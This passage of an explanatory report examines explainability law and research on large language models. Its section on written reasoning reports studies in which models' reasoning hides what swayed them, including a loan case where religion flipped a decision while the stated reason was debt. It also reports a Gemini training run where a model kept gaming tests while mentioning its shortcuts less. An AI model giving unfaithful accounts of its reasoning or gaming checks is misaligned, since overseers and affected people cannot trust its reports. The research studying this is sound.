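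Explanations may also vary in quality between applicants. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model could write shorter, more negative or less specific explanations for minority groups, and suggests that this would breach the spirit of Article 13 of the AI Act. Article 86 would be a better basis for the complaint, because Article 13 covers only information for deployers.

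### Reasoning written before the answer

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor thought that answer was right. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

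The models switched in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates. The rate was only 53.9% when the hint was the professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Young reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 with the same six types of hint. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, probably in part because the new hints were blunter and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A second way of classifying the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Mayne and colleagues add that such tests become less informative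 as newer models stop following the hints. Even at the highest overall estimate, the models fail to mention a hint that influenced them in about one case in six.

An applicant would normally see the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. That may overinterpret the gap, because the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, not to give reasons.

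In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) came much closer to the legal problem by having seven models decide on job, loan and university applications. The loan test used 2,500 synthetic applications. A language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers flagged a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the deciding model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

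In one pair of loan applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other without citing religion either time. In the refusal, the reasoning treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. In the approval, it treated the same ratio as something that good creditworthiness outweighed. The loan test produced these unmentioned effects:

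| Factor that raised the approval rate | Models affected, out of seven | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Proficiency in English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

The effects are small, and about a third of the flagged results across the three tasks have confidence intervals that include zero. The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor, although a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors. The method seems sound, since it detected 85% of the biases when the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain factors. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

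For a lender, the religion example is worrying even if such cases are rare. If the lender copied the model's stated reasoning into an adverse action notice, the notice would list debt as the principal reason, and the applicant could not know that someone with the same debt had passed. The lender could check whether the sentence about religion affected the decision by running her application again without it, as the researchers did, preferably several times to allow for randomness.

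Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model can't reach the answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research supporting this, along with a study in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this dependence by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they carry through to the answer, and links the result to task difficulty. A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a long mathematical problem but not to assess a two-page loan application, so the decisions that transparency duties cover could be among those where the reasoning is least reliable.

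### The Gemini training accident

Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful by training on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which this happened by accident. A penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

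Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The model openly discussed shortcuts less over the run, with related terms appearing 61% less often. It did not take fewer shortcuts, since features of its solutions associated with them became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts its reasoning left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the related terms stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

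The 61% fall is in the number of words, and the number of shortcuts the model discussed openly probably fell by much less. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start and they increased by the same 26%, to 126, the unmentioned ones would rise from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80.

This training accident happened in one small run that was not part of any production model, and it involved no legal duty, so it did not test regulation. For law, it supports the limited inference that rewarding how an explanation looks can make it less faithful. A company could create similar pressure by training a model on ratings from compliance staff who read the explanations but never test them. Neither Regulation B nor the GDPR requires this, but it is much easier to check how an explanation looks than whether it is true.

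Training on explanations can avoid this problem. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models for self-consistency, describes a reward based on the model's behaviour rather than the wording of its explanation. If the model's reasoning presents income as decisive, the developer changes the income and checks whether the new decision matches what the reasoning implied.

### What activations can show about one decision

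Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's computation from its weights and activations, without relying on what the model writes. Its main tool for a single output is circuit tracing, which *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) sets out step by step. Researchers first build a replacement model that breaks the network's dense activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a mention of debt. They then run one prompt and draw a graph of how the active features affected each other and the output. The strength of each link is

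A = a × w,

where a is the activation of the first feature and w is its effective influence on the next. A feature with an activation of 2 and an influence of −0.5 would contribute −1.

The graph explains a single case, as the law often requires, but it describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. LIME's surrogate has the same weakness. Researchers can partly check the graph by intervening in the original network, for example by suppressing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

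Someone must also work out what each feature means. Researchers used to do this by hand, reading text that activated the feature. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this by grouping features with similar effects and having a language model describe each group and score the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small model, they found groups responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) and used them to steer the model's behaviour.

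*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) turns analyses of language model components into plain language. Its automatic checker confirmed 59 of 68 statements about one type of attribution. But the checker compares the statements with the statistics used to generate them, so a correct summary of a misleading attribution would pass.

A lender with access to the weights could use these tools to investigate a suspicion. If a feature for religion was active during a refusal, and suppressing it turned the refusal into an approval, that would be strong evidence that religion mattered. Failing to find such a feature would prove much less, because the replacement model might have missed it or spread it over several others. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a related problem, verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, as largely unsolved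 even when the weights are public. Lenders can therefore use activations to help catch a false explanation, but can't yet use them to certify that an explanation is complete.

### What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for the companies that develop general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2025, although, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. Under Article 53, a provider must:

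- keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

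Annex XI lists what the technical documentation must cover, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods and the main design choices. It also requires "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable", which is the closest the Act comes to requiring an account of a model's internal workings. Providers could not meet this requirement literally for billions of weights, and "as applicable" lets them easily avoid it. The documentation also goes to authorities and describes the model in general, so a refused applicant would not receive it, and it would not cover her case.

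The bank that used the model must explain why it refused an applicant credit. Under Article 25, a bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot for credit scoring can also become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties of Article 13. That rule is among those postponed to December 2027. The bank would then have to describe the capabilities and limits of a system built around another company's model, relying largely on what that company chose to document beyond the legal minimum.

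None of the laws compared here requires an account of the features or circuits inside a network. A graph of several hundred features would also be far from the concise explanation that the CJEU says applicants should receive.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects compliance to depend mostly on records when a language model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with other software. A company would reconstruct the inputs, the tools the agent used, the human approvals and the outcome, rather than present the chain of thought as the explanation. If a model refused a loan, the record would show which documents it received and whether an employee reviewed the refusal, but not why the model refused. To test what caused the refusal, the bank would have to rerun the application with changes, which is possible only while it still has access to the same version of the model.

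## How the rules have steered explainability research

None of the transparency duties names an explanation method, so they can influence research only indirectly, by giving researchers a problem to solve, drawing public funding towards it, leading to technical standards, or creating demand among companies that have to comply. The best-documented example of this influence is counterfactual explanation, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind.

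### A method designed around gaps in the GDPR

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* starts from the view, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had already defended with Luciano Floridi, that the GDPR creates no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. It lists three further obstacles:

- even a binding right would cover only fully automated decisions with significant effects;
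- complex algorithms are hard to explain, especially to lay people;
- companies want to protect trade secrets and other people's data, and to stop applicants from gaming the system.

A counterfactual eases the last two problems because it mentions only facts about the person, such as her income, and doesn't reveal the model's internal workings. To address gaps in the law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that organisations give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even if a human took part or the effects were minor.

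The GDPR therefore shaped this research largely through its omissions. The three researchers wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, and they thought the regulation did little to support any of these aims.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell took the idea of counterfactual explanations from philosophy. On one account of knowledge, a person knows something only if they would stop believing it if it were false. The three researchers adapted this into a test of what a belief depends on. Suppose a man believes a woman is honest because she is a Capricorn. If he would not believe it if she had a different star sign, her sign explains his belief, even though it has nothing to do with her honesty. A counterfactual about a loan likewise shows the applicant what the score depended on, but not whether that dependence makes sense. The researchers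 also noted that expert systems, the early AI programs built from rules, had given closely related explanations.

### From the smallest change to recourse

Researchers now use the word "recourse" for what a refused person could change to get a different decision. Helping people make such changes is a much older aim than the GDPR. One purpose of the American lending rule of the 1970s was to help refused borrowers improve their credit.

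The smallest change that would reverse a decision is often not the most useful one to know. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* already recommended considering how likely a change is in real life and calculating linked changes together, such as a new career and its income.

In the loan example, the lender requires income to exceed debt by at least €10,000, so the applicant, who earns €30,000 and owes €40,000, would have passed with a debt of €20,000. Suppose she pays off half her debt by selling the van she uses for delivery work, and her income falls to €25,000 as a result. Her income now exceeds her debt by only €5,000, so the lender refuses her again. She would have had to cut her debt to €15,000.

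The counterfactual was true because it assumed that all the loan applicant's other data stayed the same. Advice on recourse has to allow for the effects of her actions, which requires a causal model of her circumstances that the lender's network doesn't contain. By this point the research had gone beyond the law that prompted it. The GDPR lets people contest certain decisions but does not entitle them to advice on how to succeed next time.

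### Did the idea return to the law?

In the 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, the judges suggested that a counterfactual might be enough. Their suggestion closely resembles the 2017 proposal, but the documents do not show that they took it from there.

The CJEU's Advocate General, Richard de la Tour, advised the judges in September 2024. He listed nine publications on the disputed wording of the GDPR, including those by Goodman and Flaxman and by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, but the counterfactual paper appears in none of his footnotes. He recommended that companies describe their method, their criteria and the weight of each, rather than give counterfactuals, and he thought anonymised examples of similar cases could help. The judges then added the sentence about changed data without citing a source. By then, counterfactuals were so common in writing on XAI that the judges could have come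 across the idea in many places.

Lawyers recognised this as a counterfactual explanation, and *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, discusses it under that heading. The commentary also criticises the judges for denying people the underlying formula. Experts need the formula before they can use mathematical methods to condense a complex model into something they understand. They could then audit the model or help with a lawsuit.

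This criticism goes slightly too far, because the judges held only that sending a formula is not enough, and de la Tour expressly accepted that a company may volunteer technical details. But few companies will want to, so the ruling gives researchers more reason to work on explanations for lay people than on tools for the experts who might help them.

### How much the law caused

Several of the methods companies use to comply would probably exist without these laws. Researchers were using gradients to highlight the influential parts of an image by 2013, and LIME appeared in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, earlier machine learning research focused mainly on debugging and on approximations that would show programmers or researchers which features mattered.

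DARPA, the US military's research agency, also began funding a large XAI programme in 2017. Soldiers and intelligence analysts have good reason to want to understand a system's output whether or not the law requires an explanation. The bibliography of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) shows the field's mixed motives. It includes a retrospective on the DARPA programme, a paper on debugging malware detectors and another on the requirements of European law.

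Engineering and commercial motives remain strong. According to a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, a 2025 white paper by Samek, Schmid and colleagues presents XAI as an engineering tool. The paper calls for ways to inspect and control large models, and to correct models without retraining them. It also suggests that businesses could use XAI to improve internal communication and to stand out from competitors.

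Counting the XAI papers that mention the GDPR or the AI Act would not show how much the laws contributed to the research, because researchers can cite a law to justify a method they would have developed anyway. In 2023 *Bridging the Transparency Gap* observed that XAI researchers had continually invoked the "right to explanation" to justify design choices while its existence was still in dispute. The count could also miss papers on recourse that build on the 2017 proposal without mentioning its legal origin. The total number of XAI papers is no better a measure, because neural networks spread through industry in the same years and gave engineers more models to debug.

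A more informative test of the rules' influence is whether researchers produced something they would otherwise have had little reason to produce. LIME does not pass this test, but counterfactual explanation for affected people passes it fairly well, although it draws on older ideas.

### The transparency gap and four ways to narrow it

In *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer argue that XAI treats transparency as a property of an algorithm and a goal in itself, while European law treats it as a means to other goals, such as holding someone accountable for a harmful decision. They introduced the term "transparency gap" for this difference. For example, if a bank sent a rejected applicant perfectly faithful Shapley values, an XAI researcher might consider the problem solved, but a lawyer would not if the applicant still didn't know who was responsible for the refusal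 or how to complain.

They think it is a mistake to read the AI Act as a set of engineering instructions. Developers should ask which design choices help or hinder the law's aims. They identify four axes along which lawyers and computer scientists could work together:

| Axis | Problem | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of transparency | The Act requires an appropriate degree of transparency but does not say what is appropriate for each use | Define the basic terms, and adapt explanations to the risk and the recipient |
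| Legal status of XAI | An explanation tool can itself meet the legal definition of an AI system | Assess the model and its explanation tool as one system |
| Conformity assessment | Many providers certify their own systems, and the Act does not address how explanations affect users | Create a common assessment scheme and measure the effects on people |
| Explainable data | XAI concentrates on algorithms and neglects the datasets behind them | Document each dataset, and distort it deliberately to see how the system responds |

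On the third axis, the provider of a certified system that makes good predictions may prefer to keep an outdated explanation tool, even though its explanations are worse than a replacement's. If replacing the tool counts as a substantial modification, the provider has to certify the whole system again, although its predictions are unchanged.

Gyevnar and colleagues worked mainly from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, and the final Act has not closed the gap. Recital 27 describes transparency as covering traceability, explainability and informing people, which is broader than the XAI concept. However, a recital creates no legal duty, and this one does not set a measurable level of transparency.

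UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, supported this work partly through a centre for governance and regulation. This is a small example of funding that depends on regulation, or at least on the prospect of it.

### Legal requirements as research criteria

Some researchers have since derived criteria for XAI directly from legal texts. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined fiduciary duties, the GDPR, and product safety and liability law. It found that each field of law requires different XAI properties, so no single method can be assumed to suit them all. Current methods fell short above all in correctness (also called faithfulness) and in confidence estimates. A typical SHAP output, for example, might show that income contributed −1.5 to a score but not how much that number would vary with another random sample.

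This analysis changed how other researchers evaluate explanations. Nauta and colleagues had published a list of 12 properties for evaluating explanations, and Fresz and colleagues extended it to 17, according to *XAI Desiderata* (Němeček, Krutský and colleagues, 2025). In *Artificial Intelligence Explainability Requirements of the AI Act*, Walke, Bennek and Winkler searched the legal texts for XAI requirements and collected metrics that might measure compliance with them. Sovrano and colleagues, who scored SHAP highest for Article 86, rely on the same principle: "the law requires properties; XAI provides properties".

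The principle gives lawyers and engineers something they can both discuss, but it works less well when the requirement does not concern the explanation itself. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) found that developers and legal experts meant different things by an explanation. Developers wanted statements to help them debug and understand their models. The experts wanted information about a system's potential, risks and limits, starting before anyone used it and covering the organisation around it. The researchers also proposed a larger role for advocacy groups that support people affected by automated decisions, and expected those groups to care more about the model as a whole than about one result. An engineer can't meet these needs by improving the faithfulness of a single feature attribution.

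### An intensive-care network under the AI Act

When an intensive-care unit is full and another patient needs a bed, a coordinator must decide who can move to another ward. XITASO, a German software company, is developing a neural network to support this decision. It predicts each patient's remaining length of stay, risk of death and risk of readmission from data such as heart rate, oxygen saturation and the need for ventilation. The training data cover 2017 to 2024. The system displays its predictions but does not recommend which patient to move.

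Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, analysed this system under the AI Act between March 2024 and January 2025. The team had five members:

- two people from XITASO with experience in software requirements and XAI;
- two specialists in the AI Act, one of whom had been an appeals court judge;
- a professor of information systems, who acted as an external auditor.

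Clinicians contributed through a workshop and interviews, and the researchers followed one of them on ward rounds.

The team treated the network as a high-risk system because Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for healthcare services. They concluded that XITASO could assess its own compliance without an outside inspector. They remark that the developer could then even take on the role of regulator, as XAI research uses the term.

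They used SHAP to explain the predictions. A heatmap shows the SHAP values for the five most influential inputs over 14 hours, with colours indicating whether each value lengthened or shortened the predicted stay. They give practical reasons for this choice. A deep network is not interpretable, so they needed a post-hoc explanation. XITASO will keep retraining the network and may change its structure, so they wanted a method that would still work afterwards. Clinicians decide about one patient at a time, so the explanation had to be local.

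None of these reasons comes from the AI Act. The paper connects SHAP to the Act in a later step, arguing that the heatmaps can help clinicians question a prediction (a way of reducing risk under Article 9), interpret it (Article 13) and oversee the system (Article 14). The legal and technical analyses ran in parallel, so the Act may have had some earlier influence. But by the paper's account, the needs of clinicians and engineers were enough to determine the method, and the Act further justified it.

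The choice also conflicts with earlier advice from Gyevnar and colleagues, who argued against the general use of methods that work with any model because an explanation tool should fit the particular system and the setting where people use it. XITASO chose such a method because the system would change. Both positions are reasonable, and the Act has no rule for choosing between them.

Hummel and colleagues conclude that regulation moves XAI research towards real applications, and that XAI researchers help determine how organisations carry out the rules. Their own project supports the first claim, since a software company spent months with legal experts and clinicians on duties that did not yet apply. The evidence for the second is thinner. The two legal specialists had assisted a government during the negotiations on the Act, but the paper does not trace any provision to XAI research.

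They also say that the Act deliberately leaves out patients' wishes, and that XAI can fill this gap by helping clinicians talk with patients. They undervalue Article 86, which could entitle a patient to an explanation from the hospital if a decision based on the predictions harmed her.

The paper warns against "XAI-washing", the use of explanations to make an unsuitable system look acceptable. It reports no comparison of the network with an inherently interpretable model, and no test of whether clinicians make better decisions with the heatmaps than without them. Both would help to rule out XAI-washing in XITASO's case.

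### Technical standards and demand from companies

Because the AI Act describes its requirements in general terms, technical standards may influence research more than the Act itself. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for harmonised standards that fill in the details of Articles 9 to 15 and 17. A provider that follows these standards gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standards cover. A provider may instead rely on its own interpretation of the Act, but it then bears the risk of being wrong. If a standard named a test for explanations, most providers would probably use it, and researchers would have a strong incentive to develop methods that pass it.

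In March 2026 Hummel and colleagues still described the harmonised standards as upcoming. Delays in writing them contributed to the EU's decision in July to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. A standard from ISO, the international standards organisation, would create the same presumption only if the European bodies adopted it and the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

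Gyevnar and colleagues doubted that standards bodies are the right place for these choices, because the bodies lack the expertise and mandate to consider human rights and industry has a lot of influence in them. Standards bodies are therefore likely to favour documentation that proves compliance over information that helps users. The three researchers saw advantages in Britain's plan at the time to let each sector's regulator decide what transparency means in its field. They also urged more academics to join the standards work.

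Fraunhofer IPA's *KI rechtssicher in die Praxis bringen* (2026) presents the results of a project with 15 companies in Baden-Württemberg on complying with the AI Act and the EU's new rules for machinery. The project covered AI and robotics in general, so it shows demand for legally compliant systems but not specifically for XAI. Fraunhofer IPA (2026) intends to feed what it learned into the legislative process, so the companies' experience could influence future legislation.

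### Real users or a checklist

Supporters of transparency duties expect them to direct research towards the people who need explanations, and there are signs of this in medicine. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) uses physicians' perceived legal threats as a starting point for deciding what an explanation should include. A doctor may want to know both why a system recommends a drug and what legal consequences she could face if she ignores the recommendation and the patient comes to harm.

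In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) divide legally relevant information into two types. Legally informative material describes rights and liabilities, for example that a doctor who makes the final decision when using a hospital's own AI system is fully liable for any harm. Legally actionable material, such as the doctor's notes, is not about the law but could become evidence in a lawsuit. Much of the interest in this information comes from malpractice law, so transparency duties explain only part of it.

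Mansi and colleagues also point out that companies have incentives to make explanations useful to decision makers such as physicians, but not to the people their decisions affect. An insurer that wrongly denies a treatment gains nothing by showing the patient how to challenge the denial. Transparency duties could therefore matter most for research on explanations for affected people, which companies have little reason to fund. The GDPR and Regulation B address these people directly, while Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are mainly about professional users, whom companies already have reasons to serve.

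So far the law has changed what researchers propose more than what they test. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) starts from the requirement in European regulation that explanations be comprehensible and contestable, and hypothesizes that methods based on arguments for and against a conclusion are the most suitable. It suggests later research on how legal professionals and lay people interact with such systems. Mansi and colleagues likewise find that work on bringing legal considerations into the design of explanations has been largely theoretical. They cite a study in which judges did not find ordinary counterfactuals intuitive, which suggests that a method designed with a law in mind may still not suit the courts.

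Critics expect mandates to reward explanations that only satisfy a checklist. Górski complains that organisations often rely solely on XAI to claim legal compliance, even though lawyers in one study of tax cases found technical explanations completely unlike the material they usually work with. Scoring XAI methods could make the problem worse, since a vendor could advertise a high rating for Article 86 and a bank might buy the method without asking whether any refused applicant had understood its explanations.

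A checklist can also improve research if it contains the right items. The one that Fresz and colleagues extended draws attention to faithfulness, where current methods are weak and which a company might prefer not to examine. A checklist is more likely to harm research when it emphasizes properties that are easy to measure but matter less, such as brevity.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply until December 2027, so it is too early to observe their full effect on research. The older American duty gives some support to both predictions. Regulation B encouraged research on how to fill in the form, such as the Wells Fargo procedure. It also requires the reasons on the form to be true, and four years later Shanklin and colleagues used that requirement to criticise the procedure.

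## How the rules change system design and company behaviour

A lender that must give reasons for its refusals can keep its neural network and compute the reasons afterwards, or it can replace the network with a model that a loan officer can understand. Some companies instead stop using the software, decide that the law does not cover it, or say nothing and wait to see whether anyone checks.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

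The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for replacing the network in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls it a myth that a company must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. She says deep networks often perform no better than much simpler models when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments.

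Her evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance far more by reading a model's results, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions, and reprocessing the data. A comparison on a fixed dataset leaves out this benefit, so it may understate how accurate a readable model can become.

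Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. This is a good argument against a surrogate that imitates a whole model, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. For example, a lender can truthfully tell an applicant that she would have been approved if her debt had been €20,000, even though that statement could not replace the model.

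Rudin's practical objections are harder to answer. Someone has to enter more than 130 factors to calculate a COMPAS score. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The score also ignores how serious the current crime is, and she suspects many judges don't know this. They could see the omission immediately in a model with a handful of visible rules.

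*No silver bullet* objects that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that even these models need explaining. Suppose a decision tree first checks whether income is above €40,000, then refuses anyone on either branch whose debt is above €30,000. An applicant who follows her path will read "income below €40,000, debt above €30,000, refused", even though her income made no difference. A readable model therefore doesn't automatically give a good explanation, but anyone can find the unnecessary condition by looking at the other branch, which isn't possible with a large neural network.

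### How an additive model supplies the reasons

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f converts one input into points. A traditional scorecard is a simple case. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) describes two newer models of this form. The explainable boosting machine learns its curves through gradient boosting, which adds many small corrections in sequence. The neural additive model trains a separate neural network for each input, so a company can use neural networks in a model that people can still read.

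A lender can make the two-input loan network easier to explain without changing any decision. The network computes max(0, income − debt), in units of €10,000, and the lender approves a score of 1 or more. Dropping the max makes the model additive and changes only scores below zero, which the lender rejects anyway. The applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 4 then gets 3 points for income and −4 for debt, so her total is −1 and she is 2 points short.

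To find the reasons, the lender subtracts her points from those of an approved applicant. Someone with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 gets 2 more points than she does for income and the same number for debt, so income is the reason. The lender doesn't need random copies of her data or averages over different orders, because a given change in her income always changes the score by the same amount, whatever her debt. As with Shapley values, though, a different comparison can give a different reason.

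A monotonic constraint allows a curve to move in only one direction. Without one, a model can produce odd results where data are scarce. Suppose that few past borrowers had five missed payments and that most of them happened to repay. The model might then subtract 40 points for four missed payments but only 30 for five, and some refused applicants would be told, accurately, that one more missed payment would have got them the loan. A constrained model could instead give both groups the same value, such as their weighted average, which would be −38 if four-fifths of these borrowers had missed four payments.

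With the constraint, an applicant can't lower her score by improving a factor named in her letter, provided nothing else changes. The Wells Fargo researchers constrained their neural network in the same way, but it was still not additive, so they needed Shapley values to divide the score.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Interpretable models appear to lose little accuracy on tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models are competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but weaker when the result depends on complex combinations of inputs. It adds that gradient-boosted decision trees generally outperform deep networks on such data. A lender that uses a deep network to assess tabular loan applications may therefore be giving up accuracy as well as interpretability. *Pushing the Boundaries of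 Interpretability* (2025) finds explainable boosting machines about as accurate as XGBoost, a leading program for boosted trees.

*XNNTab* (2025) reports more mixed results. It presents a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat conventional interpretable models on all but one of the datasets tested. On that one, logistic regression, a simple additive method, did equally well. The new network matched all the black-box baselines on two datasets and came slightly behind XGBoost on another. So the older interpretable models did give up some accuracy, and the new design recovered most of it.

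*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The paper points out that researchers who introduce a new model can unintentionally favour it in their tests, but this team had no model of its own to promote. The comparison doesn't include black boxes, so it can't measure the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although the paper cites a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against that trade-off.

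Their comparison is more useful for choosing between readable models. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which method would do best. A regulator therefore couldn't sensibly prescribe one readable model for lending. The methods that search most extensively for a short, simple model took much longer to train.

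These results don't carry over to images or text, which have no columns with a fixed meaning. A radiologist would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that intrinsically explainable algorithms can't adequately model many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

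Rudin's argument is more convincing than her opponents' for credit decisions based on a form, but it is weaker for a hiring tool that reads CVs or analyses video interviews.

### What American credit companies did

American credit companies have had to give reasons for their decisions for decades, so they should show whether this duty affects which models companies choose. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports that the duty pushed credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce more explainable reasons. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* mentions wide resistance to black-box models in finance, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, formalised in its model risk guidelines.

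Both are passing remarks in work on other subjects, and neither gives the number of lenders that rejected a neural network because of the law. The duty to give reasons was only one influence on lenders. The guidelines on model risk also made opaque models harder to defend inside a bank, and readable models do well on tabular data such as credit records. Some lenders would probably have kept their scorecards without the legal duty.

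The Wells Fargo procedure suggests a more modest effect, in which a duty to give reasons can change a model's design without ruling out a whole class of models. Its designers kept the neural network but constrained it and grouped its inputs so that the reasons would make sense.

### When audits make a company less transparent

Rudin suggests that companies avoid accurate, readable models because they are harder to profit from. A model with three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, but a company can't easily charge for predictions that anyone could make with the published rules. Rudin sees policy as the only way around this obstacle.

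But policy can also backfire. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model a firm whose algorithm may do something harmful and a regulator that may audit it. The firm chooses how explainable the algorithm is, x, and the probability that it behaves properly, p. It wants to minimise

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

- C(x) is the cost of moving explainability away from x₀, the level the technology would have without regulation.
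- Ψ(x, p) is the cost of achieving compliance p, for instance through internal checks. Explainability lowers it, because engineers can find faults more easily.
- The rest is the expected fine. Misconduct occurs with probability 1 − p, the regulator audits with probability m, the audit detects the misconduct with probability η(x), and the fine is F.

At the best x, a tiny change in explainability no longer lowers the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives

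C′(x) + Ψₓ + η′(x)(1 − p)mF = 0,

which rearranges to

C′(x) = −Ψₓ − η′(x)(1 − p)mF.

The left side is the cost of a little more explainability. On the right, −Ψₓ is the saving on compliance, and the last term is the increase in the expected fine from letting the auditor see more. If the saving is larger than the increase in the fine, C′(x) is positive and the firm invests in explainability beyond x₀. If the increase in the fine is larger, the firm chooses a level below x₀, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation.

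Suppose p is fixed at 0.8, m is 0.5, F is 10, −Ψₓ is 0.4 and C(x) = (x − x₀)². Then (1 − p)mF = 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, and C′(x) = 2(x − x₀), so

2(x − x₀) = 0.4 − η′.

| How much explainability helps the auditor (η′) | Right-hand side | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | x₀ + 0.2 (invests) |
| 0.4 | 0 | x₀ (changes nothing) |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | x₀ − 0.1 (obfuscates) |

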